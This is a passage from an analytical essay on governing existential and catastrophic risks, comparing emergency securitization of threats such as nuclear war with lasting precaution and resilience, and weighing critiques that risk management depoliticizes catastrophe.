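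Lewis-Jones also has to show that the war would threaten humanity, not only the countries fighting it. According to several climate models, a major nuclear winter would cause a famine that kills billions of people. Lewis-Jones also cites a judgment by Seth Baum and colleagues that the survivors of such a catastrophe would be unlikely to rebuild an advanced civilization. This judgment is much less certain than the famine forecast, because nobody has ever had to attempt such a recovery. *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war is as a cause of extinction, although its consequences strongly justify prevention anyway. Nuclear war therefore meets Sears's lower threshold, the collapse of civilization, more clearly than the higher one, and the phrase "species annihilation" in Lewis-Jones's *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?* goes further than the evidence.

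It is odd that states call deterrence national security if it could destroy them. Lewis-Jones explains this with the concept of ontological security, a state's sense of having a stable identity. NATO, for example, declares that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. A long rivalry gives leaders a routine and a clear idea of what their country stands for, and Lewis-Jones quotes Jennifer Mitzen's remark that conflict "may benefit a state's identity even as it threatens its body". This explanation is ingenious but hard to test. A simpler one is that leaders may believe, rightly or wrongly, that deterrence makes an attack less likely and that disarming alone would leave them vulnerable to rivals. A leader who cared only about physical survival could keep the weapons for that reason.

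Lewis-Jones proposes common security as the remedy, an idea associated with the 1982 Palme Commission on disarmament. States would seek security with their adversaries rather than against them, and would disarm together while keeping their sovereignty. Craig instead wants a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war, while Daniel Deudney prefers strict arms control that binds every state without putting a government above them. Lewis-Jones accepts that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national interest. This is realistic, but it means the framework cannot simply replace national security, as some of its supporters hope it will.

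Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* treats deterrence as itself a securitization. Each side presents the other as an existential threat, and its own public comes to accept permanent preparations for mass killing. Many disarmament campaigners want to desecuritize deterrence by stripping nuclear weapons of their prestige and legitimacy. Lewis-Jones thinks this is too weak, and that a securitization of humanity has to "overwhelm" the existing one.

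To judge between rival securitizations, Lewis-Jones uses Rita Floyd's adaptation of just war theory to emergency politics. Floyd holds that exceptional measures can be justified only against a threat that objectively exists. This excludes false alarms but does not settle the nuclear case, because Russia and the NATO countries are each in real danger from the other's missiles. Lewis-Jones has to add that the threat to the species outranks both. He then suggests that a supranational body, probably the UN Security Council, might take charge of the weapons. He admits that if action at the global level had bad effects, the whole world would feel them. The council's five permanent members are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, so the body in charge of the weapons would overlap heavily with their current owners.

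### Who speaks for humanity?

Hobson and Corry argue that existential security is itself a securitizing move and could end up serving the powerful. They say that describing humanity as one endangered group hides differences in who causes the danger and how people face it. A handful of governments own all the nuclear weapons, and a farmer in a poor country who had no part in building them may be among the first to go hungry in a nuclear winter. Those who defined humanity have also often left some people out, classing them with nature as "savages", and states have committed extreme violence in the name of humanity and civilization. Hobson and Corry therefore see deciding who belongs to humanity and what it needs as a political act, even when scholars present it as a biological fact.

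Sears came to agree with much of this. Belfield quotes a 2020 exchange in which Sears wrote that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference", and that different communities might prioritize different threats and imagine different responses.

Hobson and Corry also object that Sears, like many others who study existential risk, replaces threats with risks. Emergency powers against a threat have a specific target, such as the laboratory in the pandemic example, which limits them in a way that powers against everything that makes an engineered virus possible would not be. Hobson and Corry call this a politics of "total risk-security", and see an early sign of it in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, with its proposals for worldwide surveillance. They grant that bringing distant risks into security policy may help people prepare for them, but fear that the result would be deeper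 and wider than anyone originally wanted.

Hobson and Corry also doubt Sears's assumption that the grammar of security works the same way for humanity as for a state. They say Wæver meant it as a simplified model of how people used the word in the 1990s, not as a timeless definition. By then, half a century had passed since the United States and other countries began to replace ministries of war with institutions of "national security". The grammar assumes a sovereign who can declare an exception and an "us" to defend against a "them", but humanity has no sovereign and nobody is outside it. People who apply the grammar to humanity may therefore introduce the idea of a world state without arguing for it, or leave the strongest states to act as the sovereign.

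Hobson and Corry warn that existential security would in that case become the work of "a global security elite" that operates within existing international hierarchies and extends them. Officials and experts from a few powerful countries would decide which dangers count as existential and what everyone else must give up to prevent them. They point out that liberal governments have already justified wars and interventions as ways of protecting human life.

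This is a prediction, and Hobson and Corry offer no example of existential security having this effect. The nuclear order gives the prediction some support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five recognized nuclear powers have promised only to negotiate about giving theirs up. Even Lewis-Jones, who supports existential security, describes this as an arrangement of "haves" and "have-nots" that has failed to bring about disarmament. But small groups of officials in a few capitals already decide, in the name of national security, whether to start a nuclear war. An elite that at least had to justify itself to the rest of the world might be an improvement.

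### What restraint and resilience can answer

Sears's best reply to the charge of hierarchy is mutual restraint, because it would place the heaviest obligations on the states with the most dangerous technology. In a paper whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he asked which of eight leading states could destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or artificial intelligence. He identified China, Russia and the United States, and wrote of their "differential responsibility". Existential security can therefore accommodate unequal responsibility fairly easily. It could probably accommodate unequal exposure too, if governments began resilience work in the countries where people are most likely to starve.

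Neither change settles who decides. Sears named nation-states and global institutions as the security actors, and Hobson and Corry object to the inequality among those same bodies. In his dissertation on why states keep failing to securitize threats to humankind, Sears acknowledges that no world political body has the authority to speak for humanity. The framework does not answer this part of the objection, and even if the great powers promised restraint, they would still decide how much restraint is enough.

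Sears's framework goes beyond raids and decrees to include resilience measures such as grain reserves, but this only partly answers the objection about risks and threats. Building resilience means changing the conditions that make harm possible, which is riskification in Corry's sense, so including it makes Sears's program more sensible but also less of a securitization. If people build resilience through ordinary laws and budgets, the security label may bring urgency and money, but they don't need exceptional measures. If they use exceptional powers instead, the result is the all-pervasive security that Hobson and Corry fear.

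Bernstein (2023) describes the problem in the subtitle of *Existential security and the governance challenge* as one of "confronting the antinomies of securitisation". An antinomy is a conflict between two conclusions that both seem well founded, and the cases for exceptional measures and for mutual restraint conflict in this way. Mutual restraint consists of rules, and it works only if each government trusts the others to keep them even when frightened. Other governments may therefore hesitate to sign a disarmament treaty with a president who has just suspended the law to protect humanity.

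The intergenerational time frame causes a similar difficulty, because an exception that lasts for generations is no longer an exception. Sears's supporters could answer that governments need to raise the alarm only at the start, to get rivals to negotiate, and that ordinary diplomacy can then take over. Belfield cites the control of anti-ballistic missiles as an excellent example of great-power cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited these defenses by treaty in 1972, when each feared that the other's defenses would set off a new arms race. The limits lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew under the treaty's exit clause, when it and Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

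## The case for managing catastrophe through precaution and resilience

The treaty limits on missile defenses lasted 30 years, and the danger of nuclear war has outlasted them. Many people who study disasters think governments can't remove most of the largest dangers, and so need arrangements they can keep up indefinitely, such as food reserves, disease surveillance and limits on hazardous technology. Corry would call this riskification, though most people who propose it don't use the word.

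Their argument is about fit:

1. Many catastrophic dangers are diffuse, meaning that they have many causes, no enemy and no end date.
2. Emergency action suits a danger that someone can identify and remove.
3. Lasting management therefore fits diffuse dangers better than emergency action does.

### Diffuse dangers and short emergencies

Fisher and Sandberg (2022) argue that each catastrophic threat, such as climate change or biodiversity loss, gets much of its power from a network that also includes the people and environments in danger. They also argue that because these threats are linked, their governance has to be considered as a whole. For example, warming could ruin several harvests, hungry people could cross a border, and the two countries could go to war. A leader who declared an emergency over the harvests, the migration or the war would be dealing with only one part of the problem.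 Even a single technology can be a diffuse danger. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for instance, distinguishes a sudden AI catastrophe from one that accumulates through smaller disruptions.

However, some of the largest dangers are not diffuse. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, asked specialists which of 302 recognized hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. All 26 who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could, while opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39. War has obvious enemies, so the argument from fit does not cover it, though it does cover many other catastrophes.

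The classic source for the claim about emergencies is Daniel Deudney's 1991 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which argues against treating environmental damage as a national security problem. Deudney saw the appeal of a national security mentality, which makes people feel urgency and accept sacrifices. But he argued that a mobilized public soon loses patience, and that a cycle of "arousal and somnolence" is unlikely to produce permanent habits. He also thought that crash programs were often bad, and gave as an example the American response to the 1970s energy crisis, with its synthetic fuels program and Byzantine price controls.

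Deudney also argued that citizens cannot delegate environmental protection as they delegate defense. They can leave defense to a secretive and hierarchical army because most of them don't have to take part, but protecting the environment requires changes to how they build houses, farm land and treat waste.

This is mostly convincing, but the energy crisis is a mixed example. It led Congress in 1975 to create a strategic petroleum reserve, which the United States maintained for decades. Evidently a short period of alarm can start a lasting program, even if alarm can't keep the program going.

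The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because a danger badly suited to emergency action might be badly suited to lasting management too. Management could do little if people couldn't change any part of the danger, or if a government had to get everything right the first time. Supporters of management therefore need to show what people could change about the danger.

### Boring apocalypses

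Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) give the best-known answer in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter first published as a paper in 2018. They criticize research on existential risk for concentrating on single spectacular events, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, that could kill everyone fairly directly. They agree that such an event would be enough to cause extinction or permanent collapse, but argue that humanity could also reach the same end slowly, through several problems that look too dull to count as existential risks. They call this a boring apocalypse.

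Their analysis borrows a formula from disaster studies:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in people's bodies, buildings or institutions that makes them likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is how much the two come into contact. In their summary, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". A strong earthquake in an empty desert is a hazard with almost no exposure. If people build a city there, they are exposed, and how many of them die depends largely on how well they built it.

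Under the same formula, a modest hazard can do enormous damage. Farmers in many countries now grow the same few varieties of staple crops, so a plant disease that would once have ruined one region's harvests could ruin harvests across the world. Liu and colleagues accept that something has to set off the collapse, but it might be one or more minor events that hardly anyone notices.

Liu and colleagues support this with historical studies in which small outside shocks brought down societies that were already fragile. These collapses were regional, but Liu and colleagues worry that formerly separate civilizations have since merged into one, so a failure could spread everywhere. That is plausible, but the connections also help, because a country whose harvest fails can buy food from another. The history is good evidence that vulnerability matters, but much weaker evidence that a minor hazard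 could end civilization everywhere.

A more practical part of the work sorts vulnerabilities by how people came to have them. Some come with being human, such as the need to eat every day, and no law can change those. Others exist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes. People create some by accident, as when engineers centralize an electricity grid to save money and make it easier for a solar storm to disable. Governments keep others on purpose. For example, an intelligence service may hide a flaw it finds in widely used software, hoping to use it against a rival. Lawmakers can do most about the vulnerabilities that people have created or neglected to fix, but lists of spectacular hazards tend to leave these out.

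Liu and colleagues also count risk managers' own mistakes as vulnerabilities, including overconfidence in their ability to foresee risks and the use of probability methods that underestimate extreme events. They warn that easy technical fixes may provide only symbolic safety. For example, a government that pays for more vaccine factories might feel entitled to ignore harder problems, such as public distrust of health officials.

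### What the formula can and cannot measure

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year of an eruption large enough to ruin harvests in much of the world. The chance of avoiding one for a year is 0.999, so the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The chance of at least one such eruption within a century is therefore about 9.5 percent. Suppose also that five billion people depend on the affected harvests and that a fifth of them would die.

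| Illustrative case | Chance per year | People exposed | Share who die | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0.1% | 5 billion | 20% | 1 billion | 1 million | 9.5% |
| Half the vulnerability | 0.1% | 5 billion | 10% | 500 million | 500,000 | 9.5% |
| Half the hazard | 0.05% | 5 billion | 20% | 1 billion | 500,000 | 4.9% |

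Nobody knows how to prevent an eruption, but grain reserves and emergency food production might halve the share of people who die after one. This would halve the expected deaths even if eruptions stayed just as likely. The argument for resilience depends heavily on being able to make a danger much less deadly without changing its cause.

Halving the hazard would reduce expected deaths as much as halving vulnerability, but the two are not equally good for someone who cares mainly about preventing global catastrophe. A global catastrophe is usually defined as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, now a little over 800 million people. Halving vulnerability would bring the eruption's death toll below that threshold, whereas halving the hazard would make the eruption half as frequent but just as deadly. But if 300 million deaths were enough to make civilization collapse, the preparation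 in this example would not prevent it, and making the eruption rarer would be the better choice. The choice therefore depends on how many deaths would cause collapse, which expected deaths don't take into account.

Multiplying the factors can also mislead if changing one changes another. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding the city and gave residents incentives to return. Liu and colleagues note that the city remains unsafe even with improved defenses. Better flood walls reduce vulnerability, but they also increase exposure if more people choose to live behind them as a result.

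### Four dangers compared

Extreme climate change fits the case for lasting management well. Its causes include nearly everything that people burn, build and eat, and almost nobody intends the harm. Stauffer and colleagues write that warming makes other hazards worse, from extreme weather to pandemics, and uses up money and attention that governments need for unrelated problems. But cutting emissions does have an end point of a kind, since a country that has replaced its fossil fuels doesn't have to replace them again. And a program that moves at the normal speed of politics may be too slow if warming crosses a threshold beyond which an ice sheet can't recover.

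Precaution and resilience also suit the threat of a supervolcano, even though an eruption is a single event that anyone can identify. Governments cannot remove the volcano, so they can do little except prepare. Stauffer and colleagues explain that an eruption of magnitude 7 or more can release gases that form a reflective haze in the atmosphere. The haze reduces sunlight at the ground, and the cooling may last a decade or more, with the worst effects in the northern hemisphere. Current estimates suggest that the food lost in the immediate aftermath could equal what 1 billion to 2.9 billion people eat. The chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more in any century is one in six, yet the world has no fund specifically for reducing or preparing for extreme volcanic risk. The term supervolcano usually refers to magnitude 8, which is much rarer. Governments would probably still want emergency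 powers to ration food after an eruption, but those powers could end when harvests recovered.

An engineered pandemic fits only partly, because the danger comes both from lasting conditions, such as cheap DNA synthesis, and from particular attackers whom police might stop. The formula is also harder to apply to attackers because, unlike a volcano, they can study a country's defenses and choose a virus that gets around them. Stauffer and colleagues point out that people could design a pathogen to resist existing vaccines or exploit weaknesses in the human immune system. General measures such as cleaner air are harder to evade than a stockpile of one vaccine, which is a reason to prefer them, though no measure would be completely safe from an intelligent opponent.

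Nuclear war fits this approach least well, because the weapons, their owners and the enemies are identifiable, and governments could in principle remove the danger by disarming. Governments also keep themselves vulnerable on purpose. Liu and colleagues describe how the United States combines centralized authority to launch with a readiness to fire on warning, although its warning systems can make mistakes. This makes the threat more credible but increases the chance of an accidental war. They quote the economist Kenneth Boulding, who said of deterrence that "if [it] were really stable … it would cease to deter".

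Ordinary risk management assumes that everyone involved would like less danger if reducing it were cheap enough. Deterrence relies on some danger, so an official who proposes to reduce it may meet objections. Resilience can even look aggressive, because a country that could survive a nuclear war might be more willing to start one. Risk management can still help. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that up to five billion people might starve after a large nuclear war, and the food reserves that would help after a volcanic eruption would also help some of them. Nuclear states could also keep arsenals too small to cause a nuclear winter. These measures would make a war less deadly, but they wouldn't end the confrontation that might cause it.

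### Weaker and stronger precaution

People mean very different things by precaution, the other half of the program. In a weak version, a lack of scientific certainty is not a good enough reason to delay cost-effective action against serious harm. Most of the world's governments adopted roughly this version in the Rio Declaration of 1992. It is hard to disagree with, partly because it doesn't specify how much anyone should do.

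Stronger versions of the precautionary principle place the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains that these versions require regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He rejects them because, taken literally, they lead "in no directions at all". Every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the principle forbids them all.

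One proposal for cooling the planet is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Liu and colleagues mention that this could backfire badly if a war or an economic collapse interrupted the spraying, because the warming it had held back would return quickly. A strong precautionary principle would forbid the spraying. But if extreme warming might also be catastrophic, the principle would forbid leaving the planet uncooled too. People who think the principle gives a clear answer here have usually applied it to only one of the two risks.

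Sunstein still supported a narrower form of precaution, however. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that officials should guard against the worst case whenever it could be a catastrophe. The first reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. In the eruption example, a danger that will probably not occur in anyone's lifetime still amounts to a million expected deaths a year. The second is that politicians have a motive to delay, because voters pay for precautions now and may not see the benefit for decades. The third is Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. If officials cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, they can't calculate which policy is best on average, and it becomes more reasonable to try to avoid the worst outcome.

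In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) applies the financial idea of an option to harms that can't be undone. He argues that when regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, they should accept some losses now to keep the option of preventing it later. Suppose a company wants to release a genetically altered insect that would spread through the whole wild population. A regulator could never recall the insect after a release, so delaying it for five years of study keeps the option of preventing the harm. The public loses five years of possible benefits, but the regulator can still approve the insect afterward.

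These versions are much more useful than the strong principle, since they don't treat every possible harm as a reason to regulate. But they don't entirely escape its problem. Both spraying the reflective particles and not spraying them could lead to catastrophe, so a rule about avoiding the worst case is little help until someone has judged which case is worse or more likely. The option approach does somewhat better, because governments could keep both choices open for a while by studying the spraying without starting it. Even this has a drawback if the research makes a reckless government more likely to go ahead.

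### Where precaution and resilience disagree

People often recommend precaution and resilience together, but they can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose virologists want to alter a bird flu virus to learn which mutations would allow it to spread between people. A precautionary regulator would probably refuse, because the experiment could create a virus that spreads this way. An official concerned with resilience might approve it if the results would help vaccine makers prepare for a natural outbreak. Similarly, a precautionary regulator might keep a new engineered crop off the market even though farmers who expect droughts want it as a backup.

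The disagreement arises because precaution and resilience require people to know different things. To act with precaution, officials need to suspect a particular source of harm, such as a chemical, an experiment or a technology, though they don't yet need proof. To build resilience, they need to know what people can't do without, which most of them already know. A reserve of food will be useful whether the harvest fails because of a volcano, a war or an unforeseen disease. But resilience is useful only if enough people survive to recover.

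This suggests that precaution and resilience tend to suit different threats. People usually can't prevent natural hazards by refraining from something, so they have to rely mostly on resilience. Precaution makes more sense for a technology that people could choose not to build and whose failure might leave no one to recover. Most cases fall somewhere in between, and the choice then depends on how much people would lose by waiting.

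Resilience also has hidden drawbacks. Spare capacity looks like waste in every year without a disaster. Stauffer and colleagues note that decentralized systems may be more robust in many circumstances but can have more local points of failure, and that enough local failures could overwhelm the capacity to respond. Liu and colleagues likewise admit that attempts to reduce vulnerability may create new existential risks, much as a medical treatment can make a patient ill.

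### When nobody can calculate the odds

All the calculations so far started from a made-up probability. This may be unavoidable for real catastrophes. If so, it weakens the case for management, because managers are supposed to compare risks and spend money where it will do the most good.

In *Regimes of Fractured Objectivity*, Downer (2025) argues that modern risk governance rests on the useful fiction that experts can establish a technology's safety as an objective fact. He accepts that this fiction is often harmless. Institutions turn untidy hazards into standard measurements that officials can audit and compare, and for most technologies they can keep the uncertainties within reasonable bounds. But he argues that the method fails for technologies like the nuclear reactor, his main example, where the stakes are extreme and there is little experience to learn from. Regulators then have to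 demand an implausible degree of certainty, and small choices in a model can determine the result.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a type of reactor melts down less than once in a million years of operation, engineers would need about three million reactor-years without a meltdown. All the world's power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000, and there have been several meltdowns. Engineers therefore have to calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual parts. If a plant has two backup generators, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing when needed, the chance that both fail is one in a million, provided that the failures are independent. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance of a flood that disables both, the true figure is about a hundred times higher, and engineers will underestimate it if no one has thought of the flood.

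Such calculations often keep their credibility even after an accident. In an earlier paper on how people account for a nuclear disaster, Downer examined the assurances that meltdowns will not occur and that nuclear accidents are tolerable, and argued that misleading explanations had protected the industry's credibility. Downer attributed these explanations less to deliberate deception than to real ambiguity in the evidence, so replacing dishonest experts with honest ones would not be enough to fix the problem.

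None of this discredits risk management in general. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that risk management has tended to work better, and to cause less conflict, where people understand well how the harm happens, even if the technology is new. Many bridges have collapsed, and engineers understand fairly well how it happens. There is far less experience to learn from with engineered pandemics or nuclear war between great powers.

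Supporters of resilience can reply that they don't need to know the probability of each hazard, because a food reserve reduces deaths from several of them at once. This is a good argument about what to do, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. In the eruption example, preparation would save 500 million lives if the eruption happened. Suppose that it costs 10 billion dollars a year. If the annual chance of an eruption is one in a thousand, the program costs about 20,000 dollars for each expected life saved, which is a bargain by the standards of rich countries. If the chance is one in a million, it costs 20 million dollars, and a finance minister could reasonably refuse. Experts who can't distinguish between these two probabilities can't tell the minister whether the program is worthwhile. They can still recommend the cheapest general measures, which would be sensible across most of the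 range, and be open about how little evidence supports the more expensive ones.

Downer recommends that governments consult varied experts instead of looking for one authoritative voice, and that they emphasize resilience alongside the calculation of risk. Downer adds that restraint may sometimes be the only responsible policy. This is close to the strong version of precaution that Sunstein rejected, but Downer reserves it for technologies that could cause a catastrophe and whose safety cannot be fully verified. A country can decide not to build a particular machine without requiring proof that every other activity is safe.

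### Extinction and trade-offs

Extinction creates a further difficulty for risk managers because nobody could recover from it or learn from the failure. Liu and colleagues allow for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. Nothing could make people resilient to that, so anyone who took the possibility seriously would have to prevent the hazard itself.

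Most of the proposed routes to extinction are less direct than this, so resilience could help more. A pandemic that killed 95 percent of humanity would leave about 400 million people, and their fate would depend on whether they could grow food and keep order. People can also learn from smaller disasters. Stauffer and colleagues recommend studying COVID-19 and Ebola to see how their effects spread and where a "circuit-breaker" might have stopped them. They also say that the worst hazards tend to bypass the usual capacity to respond, so the lessons may not transfer completely.

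The lack of an end date is a more serious problem when the possible harm is extinction. If the chance of extinction stays at an illustrative 0.1 percent a year, the total chance is 9.5 percent over a century and about 63 percent over a thousand years. A government could therefore manage the danger competently and keep the annual risk at a level that looks acceptable, yet humanity would still probably die out eventually. The danger doesn't have to reach zero, though. If people halved the annual chance every century, starting from 0.1 percent, the total chance of extinction over all future time would be only about 18 percent. Lasting management can work against extinction, but only if it keeps reducing the danger.

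Another worry is that anyone who treats survival as a quantity will eventually trade it for something else. People often do this with their own lives. Liu and colleagues observe, without condemning them, that many people stay in earthquake zones such as San Francisco or Tehran for reasons of culture, history or work. But a family that stays in San Francisco mostly accepts the danger for itself, while people who accept a risk of extinction would impose it on everyone else, including all the generations that would otherwise have followed. Expected deaths are a poor guide to such a risk. A one in 8,000 chance that everyone dies comes to about a million expected deaths, the same as a certainty that a million people die, yet only extinction would rule out any recovery.

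One solution is to set a ceiling on the chance of extinction from any activity and allow trade-offs only below it. This would give survival special status without requiring governments to ban everything that carries some risk. For natural hazards, the ceiling could serve as a target for spending. For some new technologies, however, regulators would face Downer's problem again, because nobody could verify that the chance was below one in a million and not one in a thousand. A government that applied the ceiling strictly would then have to refuse permission, even though it might be giving up something valuable and safe. It could do this through ordinary legislation, as many countries have done with human reproductive cloning.

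## The charge that risk management depoliticizes catastrophe

Even a standard that looks technical, such as a ceiling of one in a million a year on the chance of extinction, requires someone to choose the number, and a slightly different number could close an industry or keep it open. Critics of risk management think that treating such choices as technical removes them from public disagreement, which political theorists call depoliticization. Rather than emergency powers, most of these critics want more argument about what causes the danger, who profits from it and what kind of society would produce less of it.

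Critics often treat three separate claims as one: that risk language hands decisions to experts, that it adapts people to dangers instead of removing the causes, and that it hides who creates a danger and who bears it. Each could be true without the others. A panel of scientists with the power to close coal plants would take a decision away from the public but remove a cause of climate change. A village that votes to build a flood shelter adapts to floods without handing any decision to experts. A minister can publicly name the companies that emit the most carbon dioxide and still let economists decide what to charge them.

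### Apocalyptic language and modest measures

In *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, Chris Methmann and Delf Rothe asked why people who describe climate change as something like the end of the world so often recommend modest measures such as carbon trading and better flood warnings. They thought the alarming language itself helped produce these recommendations. Other scholars had answered that speakers had different ideas of security in mind, some concerned with states and some with individuals.

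They studied three sets of texts. The first contained reports by organizations such as Greenpeace, the World Bank and the World Economic Forum on cutting emissions. The second contained reports on adapting to a warmer climate, including some from the UN Development Programme. The third was the UN Security Council's 2007 debate on climate change, with 72 speeches by national delegates. Emergency measures seemed most likely in the Security Council, so finding risk management even there would strengthen the argument. They looked for recurring metaphors and stories in each set.

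Methmann and Rothe take their theory from Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who argued that political groups form by opposing something. People angry about low wages, high rents or bad schools become one movement when they find a common adversary, and the politics that follows depends on where they draw the line between the two sides. Laclau and Mouffe gave the example of peasant uprisings that treated the whole city as evil and attacked it indiscriminately. Their contrasting example was Benjamin Disraeli, the 19th-century British prime minister, who spoke of "one nation" rather than a nation of rich and poor, which made it easier to deal with each group's demands separately. Methmann and Rothe infer that an enemy community invites emergency powers, but that an enemy threatening all of humanity puts everyone on the same side and allows managers to take over.

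They found this pattern in small changes of wording. The 1992 UN climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but later documents almost always refer to "dangerous climate change". The newer phrase leaves out the people causing the danger, so it seems to come from outside. Similarly, when delegates to the Security Council compared climate change to a war, one of them added that it was "not a struggle against anyone".

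The emissions reports described a problem that people could solve in theory but that politicians would probably fail to solve. They therefore presented technology as the source of hope, which Methmann and Rothe compare to the god who arrives by machine to rescue the characters at the end of a Greek tragedy. Methmann and Rothe also count as technology carbon markets and other policy "mechanisms" that are supposed to run with little political judgment. According to the adaptation reports, past weather was no longer a reliable guide, so communities had to become resilient to whatever came. In the Security Council, some delegates warned of mass migration and conflict, but they mostly asked for emissions cuts under existing treaties and help for vulnerable countries.

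Methmann and Rothe conclude that the more apocalyptic a threat seems, the less people trust politicians to deal with it, and the smaller and more technical the measures become. The study is good evidence that apocalyptic language and modest measures occur together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. Methmann and Rothe chose multilateral organizations partly because these were unlikely to take extreme positions, so moderate recommendations were to be expected. The World Bank, for example, has no power to declare a state of emergency, though it can lend money for flood defenses. Opposition from oil producers and the cost to voters could explain the modest measures just as well. A better test would compare these organizations with similar ones that describe climate change calmly.

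The geographer Erik Swyngedouw had made a broader version of the argument in 2010. He called climate politics "post-political", meaning that people may argue about whether to tax carbon or trade it, but not about the economic system that produces the emissions. Carbon dioxide is treated as the enemy, and because it is a gas rather than a group with interests, people can oppose it without opposing each other. The phrase "dangerous climate change" is also vague enough that nearly everyone can oppose it while imagining different things.

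This describes many UN reports well, but it fits climate politics as a whole less well. Australia's parliament repealed a carbon price in 2014 after years of bitter argument, and in 2018 mass protests made the French government drop an increase in fuel tax. Swyngedouw could reply that these disputes were about a tax and that hardly anyone involved questioned capitalism. But by that standard almost any dispute short of a revolution would count as post-political, and the term would no longer identify much that is particular to risk management.

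### Who sets the acceptable level of danger

Cremer and Kemp (2021), who were employed at Oxford and Cambridge to study human extinction, make the claim about experts more specific in *Democratising Risk*. They think the subject deserves serious study, but they object that a small and unusual group has chosen the assumptions and then made recommendations for everyone else.

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three philosophical views. Transhumanists see value in people developing beyond their present biology. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. Strong longtermists think that in some situations people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people hold all three views.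 They cite a survey in which only 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes total utilitarianism.

These values can enter through a definition. In a later and fuller account of existential risk, Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that, under this definition, humanity could live fairly and sustainably for another billion years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe. Anyone who accepts the definition has a reason to regard a lasting ban on a dangerous technology as a danger in itself, while someone who only wants to prevent extinction might see the same ban as an obvious precaution.

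Value judgments can also enter through arithmetic. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. Suppose a policy reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. If future people count fully, the policy saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ expected lives, or 10 billion. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, it saves about 8,000. Either figure would look like a scientific result in an official report, but a government could not choose between them by doing more research on volcanoes or viruses.

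Cremer and Kemp also worry about influence. Much of the field's money came from a few very rich donors, and by 2021 its ideas had reached the UN secretary-general and the British prime minister. They complain that Ord's book ranks artificial intelligence as the largest danger but recommends research on making it safe, rather than delaying or stopping its development. That recommendation may be right, but it depends on a view about how much people would lose by waiting, which the public had no part in forming.

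Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the debate about which futures are worth having. They want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly, and the field to recruit people with different values and backgrounds. Most importantly, they want policy recommendations to go to deliberative assemblies, where ordinary citizens hear and discuss evidence, and then to a wider public for approval. They think this would make decisions better as well as fairer, and cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem solvers outperformed less diverse groups whose members were individually more accurate. They also note that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures.

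The proposal is most convincing for deciding how much danger to accept, since expertise in viruses gives nobody special authority on that question. Hong and Page's work supports it less well than it seems to, because everyone in their model agrees on what would count as a better solution, and Cremer and Kemp's complaint is that people disagree about this. An assembly would also leave out future people and, usually, foreigners.

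Measurement and judgment may also be hard to separate when evidence is scarce. Citizens can set a limit on the risk they will accept, but if engineers can't verify the odds of a disaster, as Downer fears for some technologies, whoever chooses the model decides whether the technology meets that limit. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. An assembly would therefore need to question the models too, which would require its own advisers and a lot of time.

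The same dispute has arisen over artificial intelligence. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over decisions about acceptable danger that should belong to democratic institutions. They contrast this with the views of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. But Starr went beyond measurement himself when he recommended a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on the risks that people accept in daily life. Khlaaf and West also call the existential risks of AI speculative, and giving such risks little weight is itself a decision about acceptable danger.

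### Resilience and the neglect of causes

In 2010 the World Bank cited communities along the Búzi River in Mozambique that use radios to warn people downstream about floods. The radios are cheap and probably save lives, but they don't reduce the greenhouse gases, mostly from much richer countries, that make extreme rainfall more likely. Critics of resilience think that projects like this teach people to live with dangers that others could reduce.

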